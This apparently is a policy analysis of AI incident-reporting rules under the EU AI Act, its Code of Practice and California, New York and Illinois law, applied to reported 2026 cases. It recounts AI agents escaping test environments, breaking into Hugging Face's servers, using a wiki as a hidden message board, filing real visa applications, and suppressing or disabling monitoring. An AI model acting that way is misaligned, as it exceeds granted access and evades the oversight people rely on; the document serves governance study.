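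### Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models

The Omnibus left the other duty in place. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general models. They must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

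| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| In practice since | Not before December 2027 | August 2025 |

The definition of a serious incident does not fit general-purpose models well. It refers to an AI system, a finished product such as a chatbot, whereas Article 55 regulates the model inside the product. One model may run inside thousands of products made by other companies, and its developer may see little of what happens in them. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which could exempt accidents in a developer's own laboratory from the reporting duty.

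Lawyers and consultants already disagree about these limits. OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 intrusion in which its models escaped an internal test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that report compulsory, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it was.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

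"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, replaces the phrase with numbers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but most of the leading American developers signed the chapter on safety. They promised to send a first report within these periods of learning that their model was involved:

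| Result | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Three of the four periods match Article 73, but the five-day period goes beyond the wording of the Act. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A theft of weights might not meet the definition in Article 3(49) because it may not have injured anyone yet, but other governments and companies would want to know about it quickly. The Code also covers a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control.

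While an incident is unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that discovered a theft of model weights on June 1 would have to send its first report by June 6, an update by July 4 and another by August 1. If it resolved the incident on August 10, the final report would be due by October 9.

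The first report covers what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. A root-cause analysis can come later and should describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Other developers could learn from these details.

Under the Code, developers who report a serious incident should include any related patterns they have found in monitoring their models, such as data on near misses. This data can help explain the incident, but a near miss doesn't require a report of its own. If a model tried a hundred times to disable its monitoring and failed each time, the AI Office might hear about it only after a later attempt succeeded and caused harm.

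Signatories also have to look for incidents. The Code calls for them to check sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems to them. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has no such requirement.

Developers that have not signed the Code must still report, but they have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Article 55 does not make the Code itself binding. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would have broken a commitment, but the Commission would still need to prove undue delay under the Act.

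### What protection a report gets

The Commission has also published a template for reports on general-purpose models. The template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and so does the Code. This should reassure companies a little, but it protects them much less than American law protects victims of cyberattacks. Article 55 does not stop the Commission from relying on a report when it fines the company that sent it, and the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

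The Act requires the AI Office to keep everything it obtains under Article 55 confidential, including trade secrets. The EU's whistleblower directive also gives some protection to employees who report breaches of the Act. But neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires an authority to warn other developers about what it has learned, the way CISA must warn others about reported cyberattacks. If a developer reported a new way of defeating safeguards, the AI Office might not tell its competitors.

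### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce the duty on general-purpose models during the first year the duty applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.

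The Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million. These maximums are far higher than what American authorities actually imposed on Cruise, which paid about $2.1 million in total for concealing how its taxi had dragged a pedestrian.

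Penalties are less uniform for high-risk systems. Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of many of the Act's provisions but doesn't list Article 73, so national governments have to set the penalty for a late report. The Omnibus closed this gap for systems that the AI Office supervises directly. For those systems, a breach of any applicable provision can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies. The AI Office can also inspect the providers' premises and impose daily penalties until they cooperate.

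*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where needed. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers tell it, because the Act's most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations.

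## Incident reporting under state law in California, New York and Illinois

Most of the leading American developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice also have reporting duties under state law. Congress has not passed a general requirement to report AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The definition is so narrow that thieves could copy a developer's most powerful model and the developer would not have to report it to any of the three states.

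### Who has to report

SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Hospitals, banks and other deployers have no duty to report under SB 53.

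Computing power is easier to measure than a model's danger, but it is an imperfect guide to that danger. If a developer trained an equally capable model with less computing power than the law's threshold, SB 53 would not cover it. The law partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

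Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
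- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as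 property damage, and the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

Under SB 53, thefts of weights and losses of control are therefore reportable only if someone is physically hurt as a result, and a catastrophic risk only once it has caused harm. If a developer discovers that thieves have copied a leading model's weights, it has five days to report the theft under the EU's Code. Under SB 53, it must report the theft only if it leads to an injury, which might happen months later, when nobody may be able to connect the injury to the stolen copy. An AI agent that broke into a company's servers on its own and did $900 million of damage would also fall short of the threshold if it hurt nobody.

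Late changes to the bill narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Only the provision on deception covers events before anyone has suffered harm. It would apply if a model falsified its activity log during ordinary work so that its monitors missed what it was doing, provided this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it did, and can decide that the falsified log was harmless. The provision would not cover a model that switched off its monitoring without deceiving anyone.

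The provision also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because having to report every such deception would discourage developers from running these tests. But the exclusion does not cover other tests, so if a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer might still have to report it.

These conditions make SB 53 hard to apply to real accidents. Even the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face intrusion, was reportable (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

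### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, so Cal OES may learn of the most urgent incidents after other authorities do.

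The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report, but SB 53 requires neither an amendment nor an analysis of the cause, so Cal OES may learn that a model deceived its developer without learning how. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, promise regular updates and a final report.

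Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It can therefore ignore complaints about ordinary chatbot errors, but it could also miss a warning from someone outside the industry.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

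Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may have no chance to notice a problem. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing.

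These summaries can cover dangers that have not yet caused an incident. For example, a developer might conclude that a model it uses to write code could evade the developer's monitoring. If the model had never tried to, the developer would not have to file an incident report, but the conclusion would belong in its next summary. Cal OES receives the developer's summary of its own assessment but not the evidence behind it, and SB 53 gives the agency no explicit power to demand the full assessment or inspect the model.

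### Secrecy and penalties

California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from employees. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see material about internal use. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

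SB 53 protects the reporting company from publicity but hardly at all from legal consequences. Unlike CIRCIA, it does not ban the use of a report as evidence, so the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could use a company's report in a case against that company. It also does not require Cal OES to warn other developers, and the EU's AI Act lacks a similar requirement.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, for failing to report an incident or send a required summary. The same maximum applies to a large developer that makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the committee analysis, an earlier version would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about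 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent for the largest developers, but they can expect little of it while the reports stay secret.

Employees may be a stronger check than the fines. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, including those at companies such as Google and OpenAI (CalMatters, 2025). They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An engineer in such a role who knows her employer has hidden a reportable incident can therefore disclose it. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

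Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised one. These protections resemble Europe's aviation rule against retaliation by employers.

### What Cal OES has published so far

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and its reporting page gives no figures. The state's register of reports due to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, and showed none filed as of August 2026.

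The yearly summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few developers that any useful detail in a summary of two incidents could easily identify the companies, so the first edition may contain little more than a count. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not report incidents, or that what happened fell outside the definition of a reportable incident.

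The Attorney General must publish a similar summary of employees' reports, starting on the same date. If employees reported many concerns while companies reported no incidents, legislators would have some reason to suspect underreporting.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could have been nearly a copy of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to give companies 15 days to report, and only for incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators held out for a 72-hour deadline and for reports of incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

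Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's four kinds of incident almost word for word.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
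| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
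| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

Suppose a developer's engineers find good evidence at noon on March 1, 2027, that a model has deceived them in a reportable way, and confirm it on March 10. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on March 4. In California it could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 10, which would give it until March 25. A developer covered by all three laws will probably write its report to meet the earliest deadline and may well send it to California at the same time.

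New York has done more to fund the reading of reports. Large developers must pay assessments that cover the new office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The office can also write rules, and its yearly report must include any changes to the law that it recommends. Large developers need the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while California does not require such agreement. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that accredited universities engaged in academic research are exempt.

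Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, but this requirement and the duty to publish a safety framework don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

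Under the Senate's text, auditors in Illinois would check whether a developer follows its published framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer cannot make their pay depend on the result. No one in California has a comparable duty. But the Illinois audit covers the framework and related disclosures, not the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor might confirm that a company has a good procedure without looking for incidents it failed to report.

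In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the convergence of the two states' laws more important than their differences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those taking a similar approach. Convergence saves companies work and will make the states' figures easier to compare. But New York and Illinois have also copied the gaps in California's definition of an incident, and a 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use to an authority if a company can decide that a theft of model weights is not an incident.

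### Sorting the reports

In *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise California on how to carry out SB 53. They say that early design choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, including how to sort incident information, which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. They want the state to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents, and to build its own ability to check what companies tell it. One of the paper's contributors now works at Cal OES.

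Cal OES needs to sort the information it receives because some of it is much more urgent than the rest. A member of the public may describe an alarming conversation with a chatbot, while a developer may report that a model deceived its engineers. The developer's report probably deserves a phone call within hours, whereas a quarterly risk summary may be useful only when compared with earlier ones. NASA handles this problem in aviation by screening every report promptly. SB 53 sets no deadline for Cal OES to review a report and does not require companies to answer the agency's follow-up questions.

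### California's plans to widen the law

Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a considerable expansion of the law on November 18, 2026. His office linked it to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the recommendations:

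- Developers would report more kinds of safety incident.
- They would have independently verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

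These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. AB 1, a bill Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. The bill cannot move forward until the legislature returns in January 2027, when Newsom will be leaving office.

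Requiring companies to report losses of control would improve early warning more than lowering the casualty threshold would. With a threshold of one casualty, companies would report an autonomous cyberattack that killed a hospital patient, but not one that a nurse stopped in time. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also supports amending it so that more companies have to report.

### Federal law and attempts to override the states

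President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

Members of Congress have drafted several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would suspend these laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

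House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of them since, so the state laws stand.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule, even if that meant reporting only to the federal government. Breaking the federal rule would also violate California law, so the state could fine a large company for failing to file a federal report, even if California would not have received a copy.

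## The 2026 agent incidents: what was reported, to whom and what authorities learned

The new reporting rules faced their first serious test in July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI agents left a test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but California officials said it fell below the threshold for a report to the state. More incidents came to light that autumn, some involving Anthropic, and authorities began asking the companies for information they had not received under the reporting rules.

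### Who told whom, and when

OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face contacted it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against the company in November. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It published a technical report on August 26. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

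OpenAI's late discovery matters because the EU and California both count their reporting deadlines from when the developer learns of the event. A developer that monitors its tests badly will learn of incidents late and can report them late without missing a deadline. The complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. From 2027, signs like these could be enough to start the reporting period in New York or Illinois.

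OpenAI agents also occupied a German-language wiki and used it as a makeshift message board. A third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed on September 11 that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

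One of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In a separate case, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

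| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face told OpenAI | OpenAI's agents had intruded on its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| August 26 | OpenAI told the public | A technical report on the intrusion |
| By early September | OpenAI told the AI Office | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| September 11 | Independent researchers told the public | OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems in May |
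| September 16 | OpenAI told the public | Further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models |
| By October | Anthropic told the US government, then the public | The visa applications and several other unintended actions |
| By November 16 | OpenAI told California's Attorney General | More than 80 losses of control during testing |

No regulator appears in the middle column as a source of news. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise notes that the public heard of recent incidents in general from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI infers from this that the reporting rules have important gaps. That is probably right, but the regulators' public silence is weak evidence for it, since the AI Office and California both keep reports confidential. The companies'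 actual filings are better evidence, because the public might have heard nothing from either authority even if the companies had reported everything.

### Which incidents reached the AI Office

OpenAI formally reported one of its three incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report the German wiki incident, according to Euractiv. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted an official report. Euractiv published this on September 18, a week after the researchers' account appeared, so OpenAI may have filed one since.

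The spokesperson's answer probably explains why accounts of the filings differ. The AI Office can know about an incident, and even discuss it with the developer, without having received a report. A formal report gives the office more information. Unlike an informal conversation, it also commits the developer to sending updates and a final report under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed.

It is unclear from public statements whether Anthropic formally reported its model's access to the three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. But an investigation does not mean that a company filed a report, as the RubyGems case shows.

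Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because the one event it reported seems to be the most serious. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which disputes that its agents attacked RubyGems, believes they only downloaded public files and so saw no serious incident to report. It may also not have known what the agents did there until the researchers published. The filings alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a company does not have to explain why it left an incident out.

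The German wiki is the clearest example of an event that was odd and unwelcome but perhaps not reportable. The consultant Bas Hennis argued in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that it fell below the AI Act's threshold. The website's owners lost control of their site for a time, but nobody was hurt, and a wiki is not critical infrastructure. Other developers would still want to know that agents had found a public place to leave each other messages, because their own agents might do the same.

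Hennis also pointed out, on September 7, that OpenAI had no standard for reporting misbehaviour. Nine days later the company announced an internal framework intended to speed up such reports, and disclosed more cases. By then the Commission had publicly warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. The announcement was an improvement, but a company with its own framework still chooses the threshold for reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

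### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident in the EU?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. The table applies this definition to what OpenAI and Hugging Face have disclosed.

| Part of the definition | Known facts | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Agents left a test environment and entered another company's systems | Probably |
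| Death or serious harm to health | No reported injuries | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No reported lasting disruption | Probably not |
| Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Agents accessed five customer datasets | Possibly, if they held personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and fully controlled one | Doubtful |

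The fundamental-rights clause is the most plausible basis for requiring a report. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if the datasets contained information about identifiable Europeans, reading them without permission could breach an obligation that protects that right. The clause does not include the word "serious", so even a small breach might count. If the five datasets contained no personal data, only photographs of galaxies for example, the clause would not apply, even though the agents would have behaved in the same way.

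The property clause is harder to satisfy. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full administrative access to one, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's August report. Investigating and repairing such a breach costs money, but one factor in the Commission's draft guidance is whether damage is permanent, and engineers can usually wipe and restore a server. It is also unsettled whether "property" in the Act covers a company's data.

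Even if the result was serious enough, OpenAI could argue that the Act does not apply. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents ran on experimental models during an internal test. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system outside the laboratory to gather data about how it performs. A model that gets out of a laboratory by accident does not fit that definition well. Euronews reported the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

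One could reasonably argue that the research exemption should not apply here, because legislators exempted laboratory research on the assumption that it stays in the laboratory, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's research. It would also be strange to require a developer to report harm its product did to an outsider but not the same harm done by a more dangerous prototype. But this argument relies on the law's purpose, and a court might hold OpenAI only to the law's wording.

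Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude in the legal magazine Lawfare that the intrusion was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. Hennis disagrees, arguing that OpenAI may have filed a report the Act did not require. If so, the AI Office learned of the year's best-known AI incident through a voluntary filing. Both positions are defensible because the answer depends largely on the contents of five datasets and the scope of the research exemption. On either view, the AI Office may not be entitled to a report on the next incident.

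The Code of Practice fits this case better than the Act does. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. OpenAI knew enough to make a public announcement on July 21, so its first report was due by July 26 at the latest. Euractiv doesn't say when OpenAI filed the report, so its account doesn't show whether the company met that deadline. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for lateness at that point, because its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2.

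### Why California did not require a report

California's law defines a critical safety incident more precisely. Assuming the experimental models were large enough to count as frontier models, the Hugging Face intrusion falls well outside three of the law's four categories.

- **Access to model weights:** The intruders were the models themselves, and this category also requires a death or injury.
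- **Catastrophic risk:** Nothing in the public accounts comes close to the law's thresholds for casualties or property damage.
- **Loss of control:** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so this category does not apply either.
- **Deception:** This category requires no injury, but OpenAI's models would have to have deceived the company itself.

Only the deception category is open to debate. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models got past the restrictions of their test environment and set up communication channels without permission. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, so the law's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply. But getting past a control is not necessarily deception. Someone would have to show that the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, for example by disguising their messages as ordinary test traffic. OpenAI itself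 would then have to judge whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported on September 9 that state officials had concluded the intrusion did not meet the threshold. They were plainly right about the injury-based categories. Whether the deception category applied depends on details of the agents' conduct, which is why the office of Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan could later call the question unclear.

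Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the outcome on political compromise. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that the governor should have signed the original. Eight of California's representatives in Congress had also intervened over SB 1047.

A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. According to Boone's summary of the state's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that suppresses an alert may be hiding its conduct from the developer's staff, whereas one that only turns the monitor off may not be. If OpenAI sent California an incident report on this, the public would not necessarily know, because such reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The risk might also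 belong in the summaries of internal use that large developers send to Cal OES.

### What the AI Office asked for

The AI Office also sought information beyond what companies chose to file. On August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents.

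Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says the office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These could help with the problem that OpenAI's case exposed, because a company like Hugging Face that finds someone else's agent in its systems, or an employee who reads the test logs, may know about the incident before the developer does.

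The August requests went to providers generally, so they don't show that the AI Office was already pursuing particular incidents. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

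The first of these questions shows that, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the authority that is supposed to receive reports of serious incidents still had to ask two leading developers how many incidents they had had. The question may well cover events too minor to report under Article 55, which would make it more useful, because a regulator that sees only the worst events cannot tell whether they were isolated.

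How well developers can monitor their models affects how useful the other questions are. If monitoring becomes harder, developers will miss more incidents, and their reports may become less complete even if every company is honest. Fewer reports could then mean either that models have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding notice.

The AI Office has begun to share some of this information. On November 16 it covered incidents in a general briefing on the technology to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups. The Commission has not published the companies' answers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur.

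Asking questions cannot replace an investigation. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI published its own report and a separate independent one that it had commissioned. GovAI says the limited, voluntary investigations into recent incidents produced concrete lessons for making AI systems safer, but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow. When an investigation is voluntary, the company can also decide what the investigators examine.

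### The states and the White House respond

American authorities had less information than the AI Office because neither federal nor California law had clearly required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorneys general from 15 states together demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which gained access to several computer networks without permission before the breach at Hugging Face. California's complaint describes the models as experimental versions that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The difference matters because many legal duties depend on whether a model is on the market. An official report available to all 15 states might have prevented the confusion.

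Anthropic's visa applications prompted a federal response in October. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

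Hoefer thinks this reaction may matter more than the applications. The applications did little harm, and Anthropic had come forward unprompted, so the incident resembled a near miss that a pilot might report to NASA. The task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure, but no statute sets a trigger, a deadline or a penalty for that demand. Developers who disclose also get nothing like the protection that pilots get. Until Michael's process exists, a developer has to guess which events the White House wants to hear about.

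### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Xinhua dates the subpoena to September 30. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, in San Francisco.

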